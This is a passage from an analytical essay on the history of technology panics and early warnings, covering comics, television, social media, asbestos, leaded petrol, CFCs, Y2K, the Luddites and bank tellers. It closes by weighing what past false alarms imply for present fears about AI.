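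Wertham's papers were closed to nearly all researchers until 2010. Tilley looked for the many letters he said librarians had sent him and found perhaps a dozen. She also noticed that the children's words in his notes didn't match the book. The University of Illinois' *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.’d comic book industry* describes several of the changes she found. Wertham had written about one 15-year-old, Carlisle, as if he were five different boys, and left out Carlisle's remark that he had learned about robbery from films. He blamed comics for the truancy of a girl he had never met, without mentioning that she belonged to a gang, had run away from home and had trouble reading. He also made *Batman* seem important to a boy who had preferred other comics and had suffered abuse.

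Tilley published these findings in 2012, 58 years after the hearings. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wertham, Fredric* quotes her conclusion that Wertham "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence". This discredits his case, but it doesn't prove that comics never harmed a child. Finding that out would have taken a better study than his. Children had the most experience of comics but little influence. About 200 of them wrote to the subcommittee to defend comics, and some pointed out that Shakespeare and fairy tales are full of murder too.

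### Television and video games

The evidence about television was better, but it made little difference to the debate. In the 1950s the psychologist Hilde Himmelweit and her colleagues compared British children who had a television at home with similar children without one. They found that television did not make children more aggressive or take over their lives. Even so, an American government task force concluded at the end of the 1960s that violence on television was a major contributor to violence in society. As late as 1989, an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* urged doctors not to play down television's effect simply because the literature lacked straightforward statistical proof. A lack of proof doesn't show that something is safe, but a claim becomes very hard to refute if its supporters never count the absence of evidence against it, however long researchers look.

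In 2008, about half a century after television spread across the United States, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro published a good test of its effect on learning. The American government had stopped licensing new stations between 1948 and 1952, so some cities got television years before others for reasons unrelated to their children. Gentzkow and Shapiro used this difference in timing to compare school test scores. Children who had grown up with television did no worse, and perhaps very slightly better.

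California banned the sale of violent video games to children, but the US Supreme Court struck the law down in 2011, partly because the studies showed at best a weak correlation between the games and aggression. The American Psychological Association said in 2020 that there was too little evidence to blame games for violent crime, though it found a small link with milder aggression such as shouting and pushing. Psychologists still disagree about that link.

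### Why the same argument keeps returning

Orben thinks these episodes are so alike because society goes through the same four stages each time. In the first stage, a technology spreads quickly among children while another problem, such as juvenile crime, is getting worse. The technology is new and visible, so people connect the two. Critics usually worry about harm to children, women or some other group with little power, rather than to themselves.

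Politicians then take up the cause, because it lets them defend children and stand up to an industry. The cause may also distract voters from poverty or bad schools, which are harder to fix. Since politicians don't know whether the technology is harmful, they ask scientists to find out. Asking for research gives the politicians something to announce and brings psychologists money and attention.

In the third stage, the scientists start almost from scratch because they have no general theory of how media affect people. Work on radio, for example, is little help to someone studying television. They usually begin by asking whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole, which is too broad to answer usefully. Later they ask which children are affected, by which programmes and in what circumstances. Researchers were asking these narrower questions about films by 1933 and about radio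 by 1941, but they started over with television.

The last stage comes when a new technology appears before researchers have finished studying the old one. Public attention moves to the new threat, politicians no longer feel pressed to act on the old one, and people forget most of the research. Orben calls this a Sisyphean cycle, after the king in Greek myth who had to push a boulder uphill forever.

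The end of a panic is therefore weak evidence that the fear was wrong. On Orben's account, people would have stopped worrying about radio when television arrived whether or not radio had harmed anyone. She expects someone to invent a harmful technology of this kind sooner or later, if nobody has already, and fears that researchers would be too slow to recognise it. She criticises the slow research, and governments that wait for it until the technology is too entrenched to change.

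In 2025 Orben proposed some remedies with J. Nathan Matias, who studies online communities at Cornell. Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, begin with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl who died in 2017. A coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, while scientists were still debating whether such content does harm at all. A University of Cambridge summary of their paper describes what they would change:

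- The public could report harms to a register, as drivers already report crashes in some vehicle safety schemes.
- Researchers could test remedies while they are still studying the harm, instead of waiting until they have proved the cause.
- Panels could set a "minimum viable evidence" threshold, meaning how much evidence of harm is enough to start testing a remedy. The threshold would fall if a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests.
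- An independent body could rank products by their potential for harm, as one already does for chemicals, to give companies a reason to make safer ones.

Orben and Matias say that companies have exploited slow science to resist regulation, so it seems fair to set a lower threshold for those that withhold data. But their scheme would also have made it easier to act on Preston's study. Another problem is that a register collects cases without showing how common they are. If a thousand parents report that a child became depressed after joining a social network, we still need to know how many children became depressed without joining. The scheme is safest if the first response is a trial that researchers can stop, such as turning off night-time notifications for some users, rather than a permanent rule for everyone.

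### Rules made in a panic

The panic over comics shows that a mistaken alarm can do lasting harm. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, makes the general argument in *Technopanics* (2013), a law journal article. He defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic reaction to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. He argues that campaigners exaggerate a threat to win support for regulation based on the precautionary principle, which allows a government to restrict something before anyone has proved it harmful. He thinks this leads to censorship and lost innovation, and can also make people suspicious of one another and distract them from worse dangers.

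The alarm over online pornography in 1995 is a good example. *Time* magazine put "cyberporn" on its cover, relying on a student's study that other researchers soon discredited. The next year Congress made it a crime to send "indecent" material to children over the internet. The Supreme Court overturned the main provisions in 1997, because they would also have stopped adults from reading and writing things they had a right to.

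Thierer would rather let people adapt, with the help of education and tools such as parental filters. This works well when the harm is small or easy to reverse. It is less convincing when people can't undo the damage, as with the fish released into every river in the earlier example. His cases from the early internet provide little evidence about that kind of danger. Orben also thinks the precautionary principle is too extreme because it ignores benefits, but she concludes from the same history that governments should intervene earlier and correct themselves often, whereas Thierer wants them to intervene less.

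### Panics that hardly happened

Cohen's five elements of a moral panic (concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility) come from *Moral Panics* (1994) by the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda. The campaign against comics meets most of them. Many adults were worried, they treated publishers as corrupters of children, and groups from pharmacists to parents' associations agreed with them. Volatility, meaning a sudden rise and fall, is less clear, since Wertham campaigned for about seven years. The alarm over radio fits less well, because people seem to have felt more helpless than hostile.

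Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggested that when campaigners invent evidence of harm, it is one sign that concern is out of proportion to the threat. Wertham invented evidence about comics, but his critics could only suspect this at the time because the proof was in his private papers.

People also exaggerate panics afterwards. On 30 October 1938 the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, in which news bulletins report a Martian invasion. Newspapers announced the next day that terrified listeners across the country had fled their homes. A ratings company had telephoned 5,000 households that evening, and only about 2% said they were listening to Welles. The psychologist Hadley Cantril later estimated that six million people had heard the play and about one million were frightened. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow object that his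 figures depend on a poll taken six weeks later, after people had read about the panic, and that being frightened or excited is not the same as panicking. Newspapers had also lost advertising to radio, so they had a motive to make it look irresponsible. Some listeners were scared and rang the police, but there is little evidence that large numbers fled.

"Bicycle face" is another favourite example, which Dossier repeats in its list of panics. Newspapers and magazines did use the phrase in the 1890s, for the strained expression that cyclists supposedly got from trying to balance, and a British doctor claimed to have named the condition. A few doctors made more serious claims, such as a warning in an 1896 medical journal, quoted by Feifer, that cycling could displace a woman's womb. But other writers treated bicycle face as a joke, and at the height of the craze Americans were buying about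 a million bicycles a year. Some doctors disapproved of cycling, especially by women, but the general public can't have been very frightened.

Some technologies changed daily life without causing much alarm. Heisel (2026) reports in *Americans Didn’t Panic About the Telephone. We Didn’t Need To* that he found no evidence of panic in more than 40,000 articles from the telephone's first 30 years. Yet *Mediaphobia*, by the sociologist Cashmore, includes the telephone in a timeline of major media panics and quotes a historian who wrote that women "were forbidden to use the phone". Both may be right about the facts, since some men could object to their wives' calls without the country being alarmed. But Heisel's search is much better evidence about the general mood than a few examples.

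Heisel's finding matters for anyone using a list of panics to predict how a new fear will end. The best-known list is Techlashed, an interactive timeline of technology panics by Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University who studies how societies handle new technologies. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation* page describes the site as "vibe coded", meaning that an AI wrote the program from a description in ordinary language. Dossier used the timeline to argue that the fear of AI will pass, but Maynard's own work is less reassuring. The same page promotes an essay about what could go wrong if companies remove the "guardrails of responsibility" from AI. A timeline of panics leaves out technologies that nobody panicked about, so it can't show that people panic about every new technology. Such lists are useful for finding cases, but each case still needs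 checking against the original sources.

### Social media and teenagers

The dispute over social media and teenagers is still open. Surveys suggest that the share of American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 8% in 2010 to about 20% in 2021, though it has fallen somewhat since. Teenagers got smartphones and social media during the same years, and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt believes social media caused much of the rise. *The Case Against Social Media*, published on his website After Babel, sets out the argument. Part of the evidence comes from people who know teenagers well. In a 2025 American survey, 44% of parents named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health. Teachers and clinicians describe pupils and patients who are distracted, anxious and unable to stop scrolling.

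Parents in the 1930s worried about radio too, so parents' opinion can't settle whether a technology harms children. But a parent who has watched a child stop sleeping knows something that a national survey may miss, and there is also evidence that doesn't come from parents. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, and the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that students' mental health got worse after it reached their college. This is a better kind of evidence than Preston had, because the students didn't choose when Facebook arrived.

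Sceptics reply that the effects are small. In 2019 Orben and the psychologist Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Experiments also usually find modest effects. When economists paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, the participants' well-being rose by only about 0.09 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ from the average.

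A small average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose that social media lowers the well-being of one teenager in twenty by a full standard deviation, which would be a severe blow, and does nothing to the rest. The average falls by

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05 standard deviations,

which is less than the change in the Facebook experiment. Sceptics could say in return that the same average would result if everyone were very slightly worse off, or if many benefited and somewhat more suffered. Researchers have to find out who is affected before they can say which is true.

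Experiments may also miss effects on whole groups. A girl who leaves Instagram while her friends stay on it may feel left out, so we can learn little from her experience about what would happen if they all left together. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025), which Orben co-wrote, points out that observational studies often find worrying associations while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or no effects. It objects to reviews that trust the trials more and conclude that the concern is overstated. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) argues that scientists should correct other persistent weaknesses in the research on young people before they begin studying what AI does to children. That would mean breaking the cycle at Orben's third stage.

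Governments are moving to set minimum ages for social media while scientists still disagree about its effects. Since 10 December 2025 Australia has required the largest platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that don't take reasonable steps risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Denmark's government agreed in November 2025 to seek a minimum age of 15, and France's National Assembly voted for the same age in January 2026.

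By the middle of January 2026 the platforms had shut about 4.7 million Australian accounts that they believed belonged to children under 16, or more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15. Companies can therefore find and close such accounts when the law requires it, but the figure doesn't show how many children opened new ones with a false age, or whether anyone is happier or sleeps better. An older restriction in South Korea gives some reason to doubt the benefits. From 2011 the country barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and six in the morning. Researchers found that the children slept barely any longer, and the country repealed the law in 2021.

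Australia's regulator has asked researchers to follow young people for at least two years to measure the age limit's effects. This tests a remedy before the argument about causes is settled, which is close to what Orben and Matias recommend. But the limit took effect across Australia on the same day, so the researchers have no comparison group of Australian children without it. They will have to compare teenagers before and after the change or look at children in other countries.

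## How often have warnings about a technology been right?

Warnings about radio or comics are hard to judge because nobody had a good measure of the harm. Warnings about chemicals, medicines and machines should be easier to judge, since tumours, deaths and lost wages leave records. Much of the work so far on counting how many warnings were right comes from a dispute about the precautionary principle.

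### How much evidence justifies a precaution?

Governments endorsed the best-known version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible harm, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The EU's treaty also bases environmental policy on the principle. David Gee, who began the European Environment Agency's work on early warnings, points out in the agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013) that official definitions differ in how much evidence they require and how firmly they oblige authorities to act.

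The Rio wording rules out one excuse for delay, but doesn't settle how much evidence is enough to justify acting. *Twelve late lessons*, an earlier chapter from the European Environment Agency (2001), gives a scale of evidence from "scientific suspicion of risk" to "beyond all reasonable doubt". Under Sweden's 1973 chemicals law, regulators could act against a substance on a scientific suspicion of risk, while its manufacturer had to show beyond reasonable doubt that it was safe.

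Critics expect such a low threshold to produce many rules against harmless products. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that precautions carry their own risks, so a strict version of the principle would forbid the precaution as well as the product. If a regulator keeps a new painkiller off the market because it might damage the liver, some patients will stay in pain and others will take an older drug that may be worse. How much these objections matter depends partly on how often regulators have acted on warnings that proved false.

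### Eighty-eight supposed false alarms

The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies, published in 2001, covered only real harms that someone had warned about early and nobody had acted on in time. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none that they thought suitable. They returned to the question in a second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). In that volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms or over-regulation. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had published a first version in 2007 as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

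Hansen and Tickner count a case as a false alarm only if it meets two conditions. A regulator must have suspected a risk and taken a measure to reduce it, such as a ban or a warning label. Later evidence must then have given scientists at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. Ordering more research doesn't count as a measure, and neither does a worried company withdrawing its product.

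They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from only four publications. They then compared each alarm with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If there were none, they used reviews by national agencies or, failing that, journal articles. Their verdicts add up as follows.

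| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No regulator acted on the alarm | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

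The four false alarms have little in common. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism appears not to operate in humans, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. In 1963 American regulators allowed companies to irradiate canned bacon to kill germs, but they withdrew permission in 1968 after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. By 1981 the World Health Organization had concluded that irradiated food was safe at the usual doses. The other two alarms concerned diseases. One was Southern corn leaf blight, a fungus that officials expected to destroy much of the maize crop again in 1971. They encouraged farmers to plant extra maize, but the blight did far less damage than the year before.

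The fourth false alarm did the most harm. In January 1976 a new strain of flu, similar to the one that killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The expected epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the injection before officials stopped the programme in December because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. By then they knew of 107 cases and six deaths.

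Acting on a warning can be reasonable even if the warning turns out to be wrong. The vaccination programme cost roughly $225 million, including lawsuits, while the flu pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have fully prevented a similar pandemic, the programme was worth the money on financial grounds alone as long as the chance of one was above about 6%. Officials still made an avoidable mistake when the committee failed to properly discuss one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the flu reappeared. Some officials reasonably worried that distribution would then take too long, but they could have weighed that against the danger of injecting 200 million people.

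### What the count leaves out

Four false alarms in 88 cases is less than 5%, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution. That percentage depends heavily on how we count the 32 unsettled cases. If we count only the real risks and the proven false alarms, four out of 32 were false, or 12.5%. If we add the unsettled cases and assume half were false alarms, the figure would rise to 20 out of 64, or 31%. Mobile phones already look less dangerous than they did in 2013, because a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link with brain cancer.

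Some of the verdicts are also doubtful. The list counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though food regulators generally consider it safe in normal amounts. It also counts homocysteine, a substance in the blood, as a real cause of heart disease, but large trials found that lowering it with vitamins did not prevent heart attacks. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and published the whole list so that others could check it.

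Leaving out unregulated alarms matters more. In 1998 a small study suggested that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. Larger studies found no such link, but Hansen and Tickner don't count the scare as a false alarm because health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout. Many British parents refused the vaccine, and by 2008 measles was again spreading continuously in England and Wales. Hansen and Tickner also leave out the alarm over Bendectin, a drug that relieves sickness in pregnancy. Its American manufacturer withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects. Later research cleared the drug, but American women went without it until 2013, when regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again.

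A warning can also be right and still lead to a bad rule. Hansen and Tickner don't count nuclear power as a false alarm, partly because accidents and radioactive waste are real dangers. This shows that reactors aren't harmless, but not that closing them saved lives. Germany's closures probably increased deaths.

We also can't use the 88 cases to estimate how often warnings in general are right. Critics of regulation chose the cases, and the study covers only health and the environment. Hansen and Tickner say that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but they didn't search for missed warnings in the same way. The agency's two volumes contain dozens of missed warnings because the editors, who favour precaution, looked for them. The study does give good reason to distrust lists of false alarms, because about a third of the entries turned out to be real dangers.

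### Three missed warnings

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government doctor had examined the dust under a microscope and seen jagged, glass-like particles. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile factories. The same year a London doctor told a British inquiry about a patient who claimed to be the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Gee and Greenberg note in *Asbestos* (2001) that nobody checked the claim. The doctor thought factories had become more careful about dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases.

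The British government did not properly study asbestos workers until the late 1920s. It found that 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Ministers introduced rules on dust in 1931, but inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. By 1964 most experts also accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year. Britain banned all asbestos in 1999, 101 years after Deane's warning. A Dutch study estimated that the Netherlands would have had 34,000 fewer victims, out of an expected 52,600, if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993.

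The historian Peter Bartrip objects to dating the warning about asbestos to 1898. In *Too little too late* he argues that there were only isolated references to the danger before the late 1920s, and that people notice them because they now know asbestos was deadly. This is a fair defence of the officials of 1906, who had many dusty trades to worry about, though even they could have sent someone to count the deaths in the workroom. It is weaker for their successors, who knew about asbestosis in 1930 and about mesothelioma in 1964.

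Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. By the time doctors could measure the harm from one decade's dust, factories were usually cleaner, so their owners could argue that the figures described conditions that no longer existed. Nobody could disprove this for another 20 years. Workers also pointed to the healthy pensioners at the company's annual party as evidence of safety, overlooking those who had died.

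Lead in petrol had a clearer warning. General Motors planned to add a lead compound to petrol to stop fuel burning prematurely in engines. In 1922 Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, told the US Public Health Service that the compound would leave dangerous dust in busy streets. Two years later, five workers at a single plant died within days, after hallucinations and violent paranoia. At a government conference in May 1925, an industry speaker called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted there that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

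*Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013) describes how officials missed the chance to find out who was right. A committee studied 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers for seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might still be harmful and asked the government to continue the research. The government didn't, and for the next 40 years the companies that sold the additive paid for all the studies of it. Rich countries began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, about 50 years after Clark's letter. By then American cars were releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year. Children's blood lead fell quickly as the air became cleaner, but the damage lead does to a child's brain is mostly permanent.

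Adding alcohol to petrol could have prevented engine knock without lead. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who developed the lead additive, drove to an engineering meeting in 1921 on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol and praised its clean burning. Alcohol was expensive at the time, but General Motors and its partners also stood to make much more money from lead. Once the companies had invested in lead, Midgley and General Motors said that no alternative existed.

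The routine use of antibiotics on farms is a less certain case. Farmers gave animals small doses to make them grow faster, which helped resistant bacteria to spread. In the 1960s a British expert group, the Swann Committee, anticipated many of the problems this could cause for human medicine, but the European Environment Agency found that researchers didn't follow up its concerns until the 1990s. The EU banned several of these drugs as growth promoters in the late 1990s and the rest in 2006, almost 40 years after the committee's work. The committee was right about how farm use could lead to resistance. Resistant infections now kill more than a million people a year, but doctors also overuse antibiotics, and nobody knows how many of the deaths result from farming.

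The usual standard of scientific proof makes researchers more likely to miss real dangers. Suppose that an average of one worker in a small factory would die of lung cancer over some period, and that dust doubles the risk, raising the average to two. Researchers usually accept a result only if chance would produce it less than one time in 20, which here requires at least four deaths. Even with the doubled risk, that many workers would die only about 14% of the time, so a study would usually miss the danger. An official who reads that the study "found no significant effect" may easily conclude that the dust is safe.

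Money also affects whether companies act on warnings. Companies that made asbestos or leaded petrol kept the profits, while workers, families and hospitals bore most of the cost. In the European Environment Agency's second volume, Gee observes that the few companies to act early mostly used a hazardous substance in their products rather than manufacturing it. Johnson & Johnson, for example, took chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) out of its spray cans in 1977. It could buy another propellant, while companies that made CFCs stood to lose business.

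### Two warnings that people acted on

CFCs seemed ideal for refrigerators and spray cans because they don't burn and aren't poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that shields living things from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers called this speculation, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and soon decided to phase it out.

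NASA scientists later modelled a world in which CFC production had kept growing, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. Instead, it is slowly recovering. A 2022 UN assessment projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

Critics of environmental regulation were still listing ozone depletion as a needless scare in 1994, so it became one of the 88 cases. The European Environment Agency included it in its first volume as a missed warning, because governments took 13 years to agree on cuts and the ozone hole appeared in the meantime. Most people today consider the response a success. All three groups agree on the dates but disagree about whether to compare the outcome with no danger, with immediate action, or with no action.

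The second warning was about computers. To save memory, early programmers often stored a year as two digits, so "99" meant 1999. In 2000 a program might read "00" as 1900 and calculate a five-year-old's age as minus 95. The fault was easy to demonstrate by setting a computer's clock forward, but it was much harder to predict what would happen if banks, power stations and hospitals all had it at once. Some people stored food and water in case of a collapse.

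Organisations around the world spent an estimated $300 billion or more checking and repairing their systems for the year 2000 date change, and only scattered failures followed. The Pentagon temporarily lost information from some spy satellites. A computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for almost five months and gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

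The "millennium bug" was a real fault, as the Sheffield hospital found, though many people decided it had been a hoax. The economist John Quiggin argued more carefully that the response was excessive, because small businesses and countries that had prepared little had hardly more trouble than the rest. Defenders of the repairs reply that Italy or Russia relied less on old computer systems than the United States did, and benefited from software that American companies had already corrected. Quiggin's comparison suggests that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke, but that would have been dangerous for a bank or a power grid.

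A warning that people act on successfully looks like a false alarm, because in both cases the disaster doesn't happen. People remember the prediction and the money spent, but only specialists see the repairs. The more completely people prevent a harm, the less evidence there is that it would have occurred, so a useful warning can lose credibility. To tell prevention from a false alarm, we have to look for places where nobody acted, small failures of the predicted kind, or direct measurements of the cause. For ozone, scientists measured the destructive chlorine in the air over Antarctica. For the Year 2000 computer bug, the best evidence available comes from comparing countries that did more and less to fix it, and it doesn't settle how bad things would have been.

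### The machine breakers

People usually count the fear that machines will take their work among the false alarms. The original Luddites didn't oppose machines in general, although their name has become an insult for someone who foolishly opposes technology. They began in 1811 among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, who had worked at knitting frames for generations. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap stockings that fell apart, hired untrained workers and cut rates of pay. They often spared the frames of employers who kept to the old terms.

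In Yorkshire the Luddites were mainly croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy shears. They wanted Parliament to enforce old laws against finishing machines, but it repealed those laws in 1809. After the croppers began smashing the machines, the government sent troops, made frame-breaking punishable by death and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

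According to figures cited by the historian E. P. Thompson, the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 in 1817. By then, 1,170 of the 3,378 croppers had no work and 1,445 had only part-time work. Some of this unemployment was due to the slump after the wars with France, but the trade never recovered. The croppers had correctly predicted that the machines would destroy their living.

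A country can be better off even after losing a trade. Suppose that a machine makes cloth cheaper and saves a million families 10 shillings a year each, or £500,000. If it also costs 5,000 croppers £40 a year each, they lose £200,000. The country could compensate every cropper in full and still be £300,000 a year better off. In fact, the croppers received no compensation. The economist David Ricardo once believed that machines benefited everyone, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his main work conceding that they could harm workers.

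Most British workers also waited a long time for the gains. In a 2009 paper, the economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Most of the remaining gain went to owners of capital. Allen called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester in the 1840s. Someone who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 by the time wages began to catch up. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

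Allen's figures depend on an estimate of prices, and another economic historian, Gregory Clark, thinks wages started rising earlier. War, bad harvests and a fast-growing population also held wages down, so machines weren't the only cause of the pause. But even if average wages did somewhat better than Allen thinks, an average doesn't show how the people whose trades disappeared fared.

Farm labourers also destroyed threshing machines across southern and eastern England in the winter of 1830, in what became known as the Captain Swing riots. Threshing grain by hand had been their main winter work. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) identified parishes with the machines from newspaper advertisements for farm sales, and found that riots were roughly twice as common there.

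Richer or more troubled parishes might have had both more machines and more riots without the machines causing the riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used the fact that heavy soils suit wheat, the easiest grain to thresh by machine. Soil affected where farmers bought machines, but it's hard to see how else it could have caused a riot. The link between machines and riots remained. It was weaker where labourers could find other work nearby and stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land that poor families used, so the harm a machine did depended on how else people could make a living.

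The courts hanged 19 of the rioters and transported almost 500 to Australia. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years. If so, the labourers were more successful than the Luddites at slowing a technology.

### Why mass unemployment did not come

Some people feared that machines would leave a large part of the population, not just one trade, permanently without work. In a 2015 paper on the history of these fears, the economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth explain why this didn't happen. Early machines could do only a few of the things that people do. They also created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and cheaper goods left customers with money to spend on other things. Most importantly, inventors came up with new products, such as bicycles and cars, and whole industries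 grew up around them.

Mokyr and his co-authors accept that it took decades for most workers to benefit from the change. Their explanation depends on conditions that may not last. If a machine could do the new jobs as cheaply as the old ones, the extra spending would create work for machines instead of people.

A more recent study, by the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, distinguishes between people who lose their jobs and those who enter the labour market later. Between 1920 and 1940, American telephone companies replaced many of the operators who connected calls by hand, most of them young women. The study found that young women who entered the labour market afterwards were about as likely to have a job as those before them, because offices and restaurants were hiring. But ten years after a city switched to automatic exchanges, its former operators were more likely to have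 left work or to be in a lower-paid occupation. The overall employment rate of young women would have shown almost none of this harm.

### Did cash machines create jobs for bank tellers?

People who think that fears about job losses are exaggerated often cite bank tellers. The economist James Bessen, who made the example famous, reported that the average urban bank branch in the United States employed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Cash machines had taken over much of the work of counting money. But they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%, and the country had slightly more tellers than before.

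Those two urban figures don't quite produce an increase. If branches had 35% fewer tellers and there were 43% more branches, the number of tellers would be

0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93

of what it had been, a fall of 7%. Bessen's claim about growth rests on national job surveys, which cover more branches and different years. They support him over the longer period, with roughly 500,000 tellers in 1980 and about 600,000 in 2008. But the American workforce grew by about 40% over that time, so tellers made up a smaller share of it. It also isn't clear that cash machines deserve the credit for the new branches, because states and Congress were removing old limits on where banks could open them.

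By 2023 there were only about 350,000 tellers, more than 40% fewer than in 2008, and government forecasters expected the decline to continue. Customers had started to bank by computer and phone, and banks were closing branches. The decline came late enough that a teller who started in 1980 could have worked until retirement without being short of work. In 2008, about 40 years after the first American cash machine, the prediction that cash machines would cut teller jobs would have looked like a false alarm. By 2023 it looked largely correct, though phones had contributed more to the decline than cash machines had.

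## What can past false alarms tell us about a new fear?

A July 2026 article in Dossier lists nine technologies that once frightened people: writing, the printing press, the bicycle, the telegraph, the Kodak camera, radio, television, video games, and the internet with social media. People now use all nine without worrying about them, so the article concludes that the fear of AI will pass too. It allows that AI could turn out differently, but calls the historical record "lopsided". It also cites the growth in the number of bank tellers as a reason not to fear AI, but doesn't mention that the number later fell.

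The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) makes a version of this popular argument, observing that dire predictions have accompanied every so-called dangerous advance. That is almost true by definition, because people call an advance dangerous only after someone has predicted harm from it.

Some of the nine scares may not have been false alarms. Researchers still disagree about social media, and one reader of the article commented that the last three technologies on the list are still damaging families. Even if all nine fears were baseless, it isn't obvious what that would tell us about a tenth.

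### A culture that keeps predicting doom

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industry and society, argues more carefully in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) that popular predictions of technology destroying civilisation are fairly recent. In the 1860s, some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public took little notice. That changed after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. Since then people have expected the end to come from radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted mines, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

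Landau-Taylor thinks these fears spread in much the same way. Intellectuals describe what would happen if some process went to its extreme, and their reasoning is often sound. Some of them then publish a vivid scenario of it happening within a decade or two, which requires shakier assumptions. Activists, journalists and film-makers repeat the scenario without the caveats. The public waits for twenty or thirty years and loses interest, usually before anyone has refuted the original argument. Il Foglio's *No sooner have you prepared for one apocalypse than another one arrives* (2026) describes a reader's experience of these fears. Its columnist spent the summer dreading the heat, and as soon as the weather cooled, former AI developers announced a different catastrophe.

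This is a better argument than a list of nine scares because it explains why false alarms keep appearing. If audiences reward predictions of doom, people will make them whether or not the threat is real, so a new prediction is weak evidence of danger.

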